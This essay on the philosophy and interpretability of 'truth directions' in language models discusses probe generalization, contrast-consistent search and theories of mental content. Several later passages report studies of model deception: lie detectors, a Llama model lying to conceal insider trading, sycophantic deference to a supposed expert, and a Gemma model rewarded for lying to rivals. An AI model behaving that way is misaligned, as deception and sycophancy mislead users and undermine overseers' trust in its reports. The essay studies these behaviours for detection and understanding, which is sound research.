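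A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes fairly close. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from two models' activations. When they shifted activations away from the correct coordinates, the models became clearly worse at naming the city's country. Shifting them towards the correct coordinates helped only a little. Williams cautions that the models had no post-training on human ratings, so by his standard the experiment should have measured whether answers were probable, not whether they were true. He adds that it did not test a rival structure built from word statistics.

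Truth directions have less structure to compare than maps or colours, since the main division is between true and false. They could mirror logic by showing the coherence across negation and conjunction that Herrmann and Levinstein look for in a belief-like state. But the sentences that are true in a consistent work of fiction stand in the same logical relations, so success, rather than a logical match, would have to settle whether a direction represented truth or truth in some story.

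### Swampman as a weight file

In 1987 Davidson described a case that has been a problem for theories based on history ever since. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman walks home and talks to Davidson's friends, but Davidson thought it would mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them. Similarly, teleosemantics implies that at first none of Swampman's states has a function or any content, because its heart was not inherited from anyone and its brain was not shaped by learning. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

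The accidental model that also scored "Water fills the oceans" at 0.93 is a Swampman, and thinking of a model as a file makes the case more precise. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Suppose a developer trains such a model and copies the file to a second computer, while a third computer ends up with the same bits by accident. This is possible, but the chance is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion, a number with more than 38 billion digits, so nobody will ever find such a file.

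On a teleosemantic theory, the copy has content, unlike the accidental file, because its bits were copied from a file that training produced. Functions can pass from a file to its copies just as they pass from frogs to their offspring. The copying doesn't have to be perfect, so a version with rounded numbers, which developers often make to save memory, could keep most of its functions.

All three files produce the same activations, so this is the same as the moderate argument, except that the facts outside the model are about its past. These facts are unusually easy to find, because developers generally know whether they trained a model, copied it or tuned someone else's.

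Shea's theory more readily allows the accidental file's states to acquire functions over time. If its owners kept the file because it answered questions correctly, its accuracy would help explain why it still existed, and this might give its states functions. The same process could affect ordinary models. A company selects for accuracy if it withdraws models that make too many factual errors, but it may be selecting for something else if it keeps the models customers like best.

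### Functions from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that functions in AI systems come from people's intentions, not from training history. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded predicting text. The function of an internal component is whatever it contributes to answering them.

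A component can have a function even if the engineers know nothing about it. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but according to the abstract, the plates still have a function because they help the concrete do what the Romans wanted it to do. A state in a neural network could likewise have the function of tracking capital cities even if nobody has ever found it.

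This theory treats the trained file, the copy and the accidental file alike, as long as people use all three to answer questions. It also allows for error, since a state misrepresents capitals if it should carry information about them but fails to. The abstract argues that this notion of function fits the aims of interpretability researchers, who mostly want to know how a model does its present job and why it sometimes fails.

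The proposal has two drawbacks. A teleosemantic theory is supposed to explain how states can have content independently of people's purposes, but deployment functions make content depend on those purposes, though not on anyone's interpretation of a particular state. Content could also change without any change in the model. If one customer uses a model to answer questions about history and another uses it to write historical novels, the same activation might represent actual events in the first use and events in the story in the second. This is natural for artefacts, since a brick can serve as a doorstop, but less natural for a state that is supposed to be part of what the model believes.

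A model's training history may also be more useful to researchers than the abstract suggests. If they know that training rewarded answers that raters believed, they have a reason to test the model on common misconceptions. But the history only helps them choose the tests. The accidental file would behave the same way on those tests, whatever its states represent.

### A truth direction after three kinds of training

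Suppose researchers find a truth direction in three models. The first is a base model, the second was post-trained on human ratings, and the third was post-trained on mathematics and programming problems, with a program accepting or rejecting each answer. All three models use the direction when they produce outputs. The table shows what the direction would represent according to each theory. The entries for checked answers apply each theory's principles to this kind of training.

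| Theory | Base model | Tuned on human ratings | Trained on checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Perhaps truth, in limited domains | Truth, where raters rewarded factual accuracy | Truth, on subjects that the checks cover |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | Which words occur together | What people believe | What people believe, if they wrote the answers; otherwise less clear |
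| Williams | Truth, if matching the facts improves prediction more than matching word statistics does | Truth, if matching the facts makes answers more accurate than matching word statistics does | The same, with accepted answers as the measure |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Truth, if tracking it helped to predict text | Truth, if tracking it earned better ratings | Truth, if tracking it got answers accepted |
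| Deployment functions | Truth, if people use the model to get facts and the direction helps by tracking them | The same | The same |

Suppose that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" scores 0.85 in each model. If the direction represents truth, the models have misrepresented Australia. If it represents which words occur together, the score is not a mistake, because "Sydney" and "Australia" often occur together. If it represents what people believe, we would have to ask people before deciding whether the models were wrong. The probe's accuracy drops by the same amount in every case, because the sentence is labeled 0.

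Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because models learn under such different pressures than people do. A direction might track a property that is useful for prediction and that no human word names, but that agrees with truth on the simple statements used in probing experiments.

When a model is tuned on human ratings, the direction's function depends partly on why the direction is still there. Pre-training may have produced it, and tuning may have left it alone. If feathers first kept animals warm and later helped them to fly, they acquired a new function because natural selection went on preserving them for flight. Tuning could likewise give an old direction a new function, if changing the direction would have made the ratings worse. But surviving tuning is not enough to give a direction the function of tracking the truth,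 because direct preference optimization also keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, and this alone could preserve a direction that contributed nothing to accuracy.

The best case for content about something other than opinion comes from training in which a program checks the model's answers. If the program verifies each step of a proof, the model can earn its reward without any rater believing the theorem. But the reward depends on exactly what the program checks. Code can pass every test and still contain a bug, so training might select for states that track whether code will pass the tests rather than whether it is correct. And if the program only compares the model's answer with one that a person wrote down, training rewards the model for repeating that person's mistakes.

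Proofs and code are also very different from the sentences used in most truth probes. A direction that helped a model get sums right may have acquired the function of tracking whether sums are right, but that doesn't give it the function of tracking whether statements about the location of Paris are right. It would have that function only if it had also helped the model with statements about cities, in training where getting them right made a difference.

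## How well truth directions generalize

A state can have the function of tracking truth across subjects only if it separates true statements from false ones about cities, chemical elements and sums alike. Researchers test for this by training a probe on one kind of statement and applying it, unchanged, to another. A probe that has learned something specific to its training sentences will fail this test, even if it was nearly perfect on new sentences of the original kind.

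### An early classifier and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected models to track whether statements are true because this would help them predict text. For example, the sentence after "The sun orbits the Earth" is quite likely to describe that claim as an old misconception, while the sentence after "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be about other planets.

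"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses 6,084 statements on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general scientific facts. Most came from tables, so a true statement might give hydrogen its correct atomic number, and a false one might give it another element's. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. The network had three hidden layers, which made it more powerful than a linear probe. Using activations from the language model's best layer, it classified 71 per cent of the statements correctly for Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent for the later Llama-2-7B. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69 per cent on elements to 92 per cent on cities. Asking OPT itself whether the statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about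 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

The network had evidently learned something that applied across topics. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether it was truth. They rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, Llama 30B, and its accuracy on scientific facts was 81 to 83 per cent, depending on the layer. When they negated the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. Adding the affirmative versions of the test sentences and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

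Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit the original labels about as well as truth does, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and written in the style of Wikipedia. A probe that tracked "true and contains no negation" would call every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would judge each negated sentence as it judged the original and be right only about 18 per cent of the time. The actual results lie between these two figures, which suggests that the probes tracked something messier than either.

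Changes other than negation also cause problems. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) retested the same kind of classifier on altered versions of statements, using the layer that had worked best on the originals, and concluded that truth representations rely on superficial resemblance.

### Two directions instead of one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) offers an explanation for the failure on negation. The paper found that true and false statements separate along two directions. One is general, so true statements lie on the same side of it whether or not they contain a negation. The other depends on polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), and true and false statements switch sides along it when the polarity changes.

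A simplified example shows how this misleads a probe. Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, and an activation has one coordinate along each. On the general direction, true statements have 1 and false ones −1. On the polarity-sensitive direction, true affirmative statements have 2 and false ones −2, while true negated statements have −2 and false ones 2. The two coordinates always have the same sign in affirmative sentences, so training a probe only on these gives it no information that would favor the general direction. The probe will tend to weight each coordinate in proportion to the gap between its true and false values, which gives w = (1, 2). The last column of the table shows the results if the general direction is stronger, with sizes of 2 and 1, so that training gives w = (2, 1).

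| Statement | True? | w · h, polarity-sensitive direction stronger | w · h, general direction stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −1 − 4 = −5 | −4 − 1 = −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | 1 − 4 = −3 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 + 4 = 3 | −4 + 1 = −3 |

Both probes classify every affirmative sentence correctly, but one of them gets every negated sentence wrong. Training on both kinds of sentences fixes this, because then only the general coordinate consistently predicts truth.

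Bürger and colleagues built a lie detector on the general direction. Their conference abstract reports 95 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 82 per cent on more complex lies, although slides for a talk on *Truth is Universal* give 93.8 per cent for a linear classifier on lies in 52 realistic scenarios. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of several narrower features, which could stop varying together on unfamiliar text, such as French. Bürger replied that they could not rule this out, but that the direction had transferred to new topics, new statement types and sentences ending in other punctuation marks.

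### Looking for consistency instead of labels

All these probes learned from labels, which record what people take to be true rather than what the model believes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They called their method contrast-consistent search.

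It starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activation for each version. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the answer word itself should no longer tell the two apart. A linear probe then gives the versions the scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss, averaged over all the questions:

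L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two scores sum to one. A probe could achieve this by giving every sentence 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the lower score towards zero. The loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 when p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, and 0.25 when both scores are 0.5.

Nothing in this formula refers to truth. Suppose we swap "true" and "false" by replacing every score p with 1 − p. If the scores are exactly consistent, then p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, so the swap exchanges the scores for "Yes" and "No". They still sum to one, so the first term is still zero. The second term depends only on the lower score, so it doesn't change either. A probe that classifies "cats are mammals" as true therefore has the same loss as the inverted probe, which classifies it as false.

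When the scores are not exactly consistent, the swap can change the result. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas the swapped scores, 0.1 and 0.8, give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. This difference reflects only the formula's slight bias towards low scores and is unrelated to which answer is right.

Burns and colleagues note that their loss does not determine which side of the probe means "Yes". When they measured accuracy, they tried both and kept the better one, so no probe could score below 50 per cent. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "Yes" side without labels. This makes sense because swapping "true" and "false" throughout a language makes "and" behave like "or".

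Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers (UnifiedQA's) fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy did not fall. Its probes also transferred between quite different tasks, for instance from product reviews to common-sense reasoning.

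Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be consistent in the same way. For example, a probe could track whether a question has an even number of letters, with p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if it does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The scores always sum to one and are always confident, so the loss is zero, its minimum. They also proved that, once the bias in the formula is removed, one can turn any probe into a probe for any other such property without changing its loss. The proofs do not show that a linear probe could compute every such property or that training would find such a probe, so the researchers also ran experiments.

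In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, a set of film reviews and looked for a probe that would separate positive reviews from negative ones. Then they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, they inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

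Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs, since a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt. Another experiment makes that explanation less likely. They told the model that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, and did not state her answer to the test question. Almost half of the probes trained with the consistency loss gave Alice's wrong answer about companies, while doing well on other topics. Two simpler methods, which look only for the most prominent differences between activations, mostly gave the correct answer.

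Keeping track of what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs may be roughly consistent, so adding more logical constraints might not single out the model's own beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar argument with probabilities. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed always add up to one.

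They also tried the method on Llama 30B with simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not the sentences were true. The probe had learned to recognize negation, even though subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent this.

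### Negated facts, counting and sums

In their later experiments, Poulis and colleagues used labels again but examined every layer. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means perfect separation with the false statements scoring higher.

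In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it almost always scored true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", below false ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negated statements well.

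The two directions explain the change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general one for about 10 per cent. Variation is proportional to the square of distance, so this roughly matches the 2 to 1 ratio of distances in the example where negated sentences were classified backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one, whose share was shrinking. The structure found at layer 12 therefore describes only one stage of the model's processing.

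Testing only affirmative sentences at layer 7 would have seemed to reveal a nearly perfect truth direction, but that label would have been wrong for that layer. Depending on the theory of content, one might say that the early layers represent something other than truth, or that they have not yet combined the fact with the "not" in a negated sentence.

Poulis and colleagues then tested harder statements. A probe trained on simple facts also worked for conjunctions, such as the claim that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. It did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on a similar task did not help. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can check both without counting, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, and most of the drop appeared as soon as the list had three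 cities. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain some information about the answer.

Sums showed the same pattern. Probes did well on statements with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but probes trained on statements with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on statements with three.

These failures are weaker evidence against a general truth direction than the failure on negation. The model may not have computed whether the count is right by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case there is no judgment for the direction to represent. Similarly, someone who glances at a list of five cities without counting them has no belief about the number. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would help to test this explanation, but Poulis and colleagues did not do so. Their harder statements are also longer, and all four of their models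 are small (2 to 9 billion parameters).

Some of the most impressive transfer was from arithmetic to geography. At layer 25, a probe trained only on sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and conjoined statements about cities. Sums and statements about cities have very little vocabulary in common, so shared wording can't easily explain this result. It suggests that the model represents the correctness of both in partly the same way, as a general truth-tracking function would require.

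The truth direction also depends on the task the model is given. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the city statements, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those found without the question, although different wordings of the question produced similar directions. With the question added, the probe trained on simple sums reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the city statements. Placing nonsense such as "Green table running bright." before the statement changed the directions less and did not improve transfer. Perhaps a model does not always evaluate a sentence when it only has to read it. Burns and colleagues had already acknowledged that their method needs a model that actively evaluates the truth of its input.

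### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. They compiled true and false statements of five kinds:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
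- Ethical: descriptions of actions, which the model calls wrong or not wrong.

A linear probe trained on any one of these kinds transferred well to the others in Llama-3.3-70B, which is almost nine times as large as the model Poulis and colleagues mainly used. The probe also transferred to some tests in which Llama itself lies in pursuit of a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

It failed on two further tests, where the AUROC was about 0.55. One concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again after a message from a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favoured a particular answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5 per cent of cases. They counted these cases as lies and compared them with cases where the expert favoured the model's original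 answer.

But a model that gives way to a professor of physics may have been persuaded. If so, a probe for what the model takes to be true should not register a lie. The model switched answers less often when it had been confident, which fits persuasion but would also fit reluctant lying. Probes trained on the sycophancy cases themselves separated them almost perfectly, so the activations do differ. Still, those probes may have detected only that the expert's answer differed from the one the model would otherwise have given, which would also be true if the model had been persuaded.

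In the other test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted true statements as the lies, since the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked literal truth should have had an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether the model met the user's expectations should have been near 1. The actual AUROC was 0.55, which fits neither. A probe trained on these cases and tested on the ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it ranked most pairs of true and false statements the wrong way round.

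When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data together, it did well on every test. They conclude that a general direction exists even though probes trained on a single kind of statement miss it. Their point about method is fair, since a failed transfer shows only that one probe did not find a shared direction. But it is misleading to say that the combined probe tracks truth. To do well on every test, it has to classify "Paris is in France" as honest in an ordinary conversation and as dishonest when the model is playing a liar. It also has to treat a correct statement about Frodo like a correct statement about Paris. Something like "the right thing to say in this context" would describe the pattern better.

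### Comparing directions

Part of the disagreement about whether models have one truth direction or many comes from how researchers compare directions. The usual measure, cosine similarity, depends on the angle between two directions and treats every dimension alike. Suppose one probe has weights (1, 5) and another has weights (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 25)/26, or about −0.92, so they are nearly opposite. Yet if the activations never vary in the second dimension, both probes give every statement the same score, up to a constant.

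Ying and colleagues used a version that takes this into account:

similarity = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores, before the sigmoid, on the test data. These activations had 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lay in fewer than 100. The new measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. Poulis and colleagues used ordinary cosine similarity, so the nearly perpendicular directions they found under different prompts may exaggerate the difference. However, transfer between the prompts also fell sharply at some layers.

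Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by training a probe on all the kinds of data, removing its direction from the activations, and training another on what remained. They repeated this several times and found several perpendicular directions that worked for every kind. After removing these, and others that only some kinds shared, they could still find directions that were accurate for one kind and close to chance for the rest. They call this a spectrum, from general to specific. This means that a probe trained on a single kind of statement usually finds a blend of general and specific directions, and that both sides in the earlier dispute had evidence for something real.

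Post-training changes where truth directions lie. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 and 0.62. Two pairs of Alibaba models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers constrained the probe's weights more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. For teleosemantics, the result makes it less plausible that post-training leaves the old directions unchanged, but it doesn't show that they have acquired a new function, because a change in geometry could be a side effect of training for something else.

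### A stable vehicle

Any theory that assigns content to a model's internal states needs those states to recur across contexts, whether the content comes from training or from the words people use. If every topic and sentence form had its own unrelated direction, no single state could mean "true". Models do seem to have such a state in their middle layers for simple statements, and it persists across negation, conjunction and a change of topic from arithmetic to cities. The evidence is much weaker for statements that take several steps to check and for conversations in which the model defers to a user.

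A single layer can have several truth directions that generalize, and the best one changes with the layer and the prompt. Transfer tests cannot show which of these directions, if any, the model uses to produce its answers.

Every transfer test rules out some candidates for a direction's content. A direction that classifies negated sentences correctly does not mean "true and contains no negation", and one that treats sentences about Frodo and Paris alike probably does not mean "true of the actual world". Researchers could also write sentences whose truth differs from what textbooks assert or what most people believe, as long as they know which of the sentences are true.

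Testing how a probe generalizes cannot detect the differences that concern externalists. The twin models of 1750 have the same activations for every sentence, so a probe trained on affirmative statements about water would fail on negated ones at the same layers on both planets, and would recover at the same layers too.

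## Whether the direction tracks truth, the training text or human opinion

Even a direction that generalizes well may track something other than truth. The true statements in a probing dataset are mostly the same ones that textbooks assert, people believe, and a helpful assistant would give as answers. If an activation correlates equally well with all of these properties, some further fact must determine which one it represents.

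### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a fox in poor light. If the state means "dog", the person has mistaken the fox for a dog, much as the frog mistook the pellet for a fly. But the state could just as well mean "dog or fox", and then the person has made no mistake. Philosophers have proposed several reasons to prefer "dog", including the state's function, but have not agreed on any of them.

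For a truth direction, three of the candidates lie along the causal chain that leads from the facts, through people's beliefs, to the text they write. A fourth candidate comes from the way people use models. A model can play a character, and the direction might track what that character would assert. The candidates agree about most sentences, but experimenters can create situations in which they disagree:

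| Statement and situation | True? | Asserted in training text? | Believed by most people today? | Asserted by the current role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", with no other text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Cakes are usually baked at 450°F", after training on documents that assert this | No | Yes, in the newest documents | No | Yes, if the training worked |
| "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", while the model plays Charles Darwin | No | Mostly no | No | Yes |
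| "The Earth is larger than the sun", after a user declares an "opposite day" | No | No | No | Yes |

Being asserted in training text involves more than being a probable string of words. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used negated sentences to test whether probes track only probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although this makes the sentence false. Across the paper's negated statements about cities, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to recognize probable endings in text that stated no facts, and these probes did worse than chance on statements where probability and truth conflict. So the models' activations contain information about truth beyond how likely the wording is. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not separate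 truth from common belief, because they used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

### Two labels for the same data

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game that reproduces the disjunction problem on a small scale. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. When the speaker is an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies would therefore have exactly the same training data whether the researcher meant it to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

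With rivals, the labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite. One version of Google's Gemma-2-9B had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained on its conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer was therefore 0.994. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. Someone who had only the first probe and called it a truth probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth when it lied.

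The ally data don't determine how a probe will behave with rivals. Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama-3.1-8B that had both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth and the other had 0.986.

Adding rivals to the training data separates truth from the prescribed answer, but other confounds remain. The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may have been detecting a copy of that part of the prompt.

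### Why predicting text can produce a truth direction

How plausible each candidate is also depends on why a model would have a truth direction at all. Azaria and Mitchell expected that keeping track of truth would help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it helps because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that describes the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

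They studied this in an artificial world where each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Otherwise, the program that generates the text picks both at random, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". A single hidden "truth bit" thus governs each example, and the first pair gives the model evidence about its value.

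Suppose there are 1,024 possible attributes and ρ = 0.8. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores the first pair should give "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.8 after "Japan" and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other attributes. Its average loss on the last token is then about 2.72 bits. A model that tracks the truth bit has no loss on true examples, because it can predict "Tokyo" with certainty. On false examples, it has to spread its probability over 1,024 attributes, so its loss is 10 bits. A fifth of the examples are false, so its average loss is 2 bits, which is 0.72 bits lower than the first model's.

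When there are very many attributes, the saving approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

which is the uncertainty about the truth bit itself. The saving is largest, one bit, when half the examples are true. It is 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, since a model that always assumes the text is true will then rarely be wrong.

Even the small saving produced a truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. It memorized the correct pairs within about 1,000 training steps. True and false examples suddenly became linearly separable only after about 7,500 steps, at about the time the model became less confident about the second attribute in false examples. The direction appeared later when ρ was higher, and in the fully trained models it never appeared when every example was true.

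### How the direction forms

In the simplest version of the model, every token has its own coordinate, so one can follow the calculation. When the model reads "France", it adds to the coordinate for "Paris", the attribute it expects. When it reads the attribute that is actually there, it subtracts from that attribute's coordinate. If the attribute is "Paris", the two changes cancel. If it is "Lima", the model is left with a positive number for "Paris" and a negative one for "Lima". (The model makes a similar comparison between the subjects.)

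Suppose an activation also has one coordinate that is always 1. If we list this coordinate first, followed by those for "Paris" and "Lima", a true pair gives (1, 0, 0) and a false one gives (1, 1, −1). The first coordinate is 1 in both, so it cannot separate them. But transformers also have a normalization step that rescales each activation to a fixed length, here 1. The true pair already has length 1, so it doesn't change. The false pair has length √3, so it becomes about (0.58, 0.58, −0.58). The first coordinate is now 1 for true pairs and about 0.58 for false ones, whatever the subject and attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalization step, no linear probe could separate true from false examples in this model.

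The rescaling also makes the model's predictions more confident after a true pair, which lowers its loss. The separation is therefore useful for the model's predictions as well as for training a probe.

Ordinary language models show signs of something similar. When Ravfogel and colleagues put two false sentences before a factual sentence, instead of two true ones, Llama-3-8B's probability for the correct last word fell by a factor of about 4.6. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is weaker. In a set of 2,913 news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But "certain-false" means that the article presents the event as not having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign would get this label, so the result concerns denials rather than falsehoods.

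Ravfogel and colleagues regard this as one possible mechanism, not necessarily the one in large models. They also point out that "truth" in their artificial world means the attribute that usually follows a given subject in the training data.

### Swapping the facts

Suppose we swap "Paris" and "Tokyo" throughout the artificial text, so true examples pair France with "Tokyo" and Japan with "Paris". In the simplest model, the trained weights start at zero and each token has its own coordinate, so nothing favours either name before training. Training on the new text therefore produces the same weights as before, but with the two names' coordinates swapped. The model now predicts "Tokyo" after "France", so "Tokyo" cancels instead of "Paris". As a result, "France Tokyo" and "France Paris" switch sides of the direction.

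The direction tracks the training text. If researchers labeled the examples using an atlas, the probe would misclassify every statement that links France or Japan to either of these cities. With 100 countries and two statements about each, it would still classify 196 of the 200 statements correctly, or 98 per cent.

If the model has beliefs at all, we can describe them in two ways. If the people who wrote the text used the names as we do and were mistaken about two capitals, the model has acquired their false beliefs. If the writers instead call the city on the Seine "Tokyo" and the one in Japan "Paris", the model's beliefs are true but it expresses them in a different language, and the researchers have mislabeled the sentences by reading them as English. The weights, activations and probe are the same in both cases.

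The artificial world cannot settle this because it contains only tokens, not cities. In the real world, as in the arthritis case, more text would help. If the writers still put the Louvre in "Paris", they are probably mistaken about the capital, but if they put it in "Tokyo", they are probably using the names differently. Still, a whole community could be deceived about two cities and continue to refer to them, as people were deceived about Gödel in Kripke's example. An externalist therefore needs to know which cities the writers' use of the names traces back to.

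The swap separates truth from agreement with the training text only if the writers were mistaken, in which case the direction tracks the text and not the truth. If they used the names differently, it tracks both. So whether an experiment shows that a direction tracks text rather than truth can depend on outside facts about what the text means.

### When falsehoods are consistent

Real training might favour the truth, because facts fit together and mistakes usually don't. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov then compared the probability the model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all possible errors. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would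 make these two equal.

When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the time. This fell to 48.8 per cent when all the errors for a type of problem followed one false rule, and differences in the length of the solutions explained the small shortfall from 50 per cent. The results were similar in models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions by four to one, the model preferred the error in 90 per cent of pairs. The model slightly preferred the truth to one false rule of a different kind, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

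Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names according to a fixed list, for instance "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text did not prefer the originals. This experiment resembles the swapped world and has the same ambiguity. The replacements turn "Paris is the capital of France" into "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is true if the words have their usual meanings. If the new names are instead read as a code for the old ones, all of the altered text is as accurate as the original.

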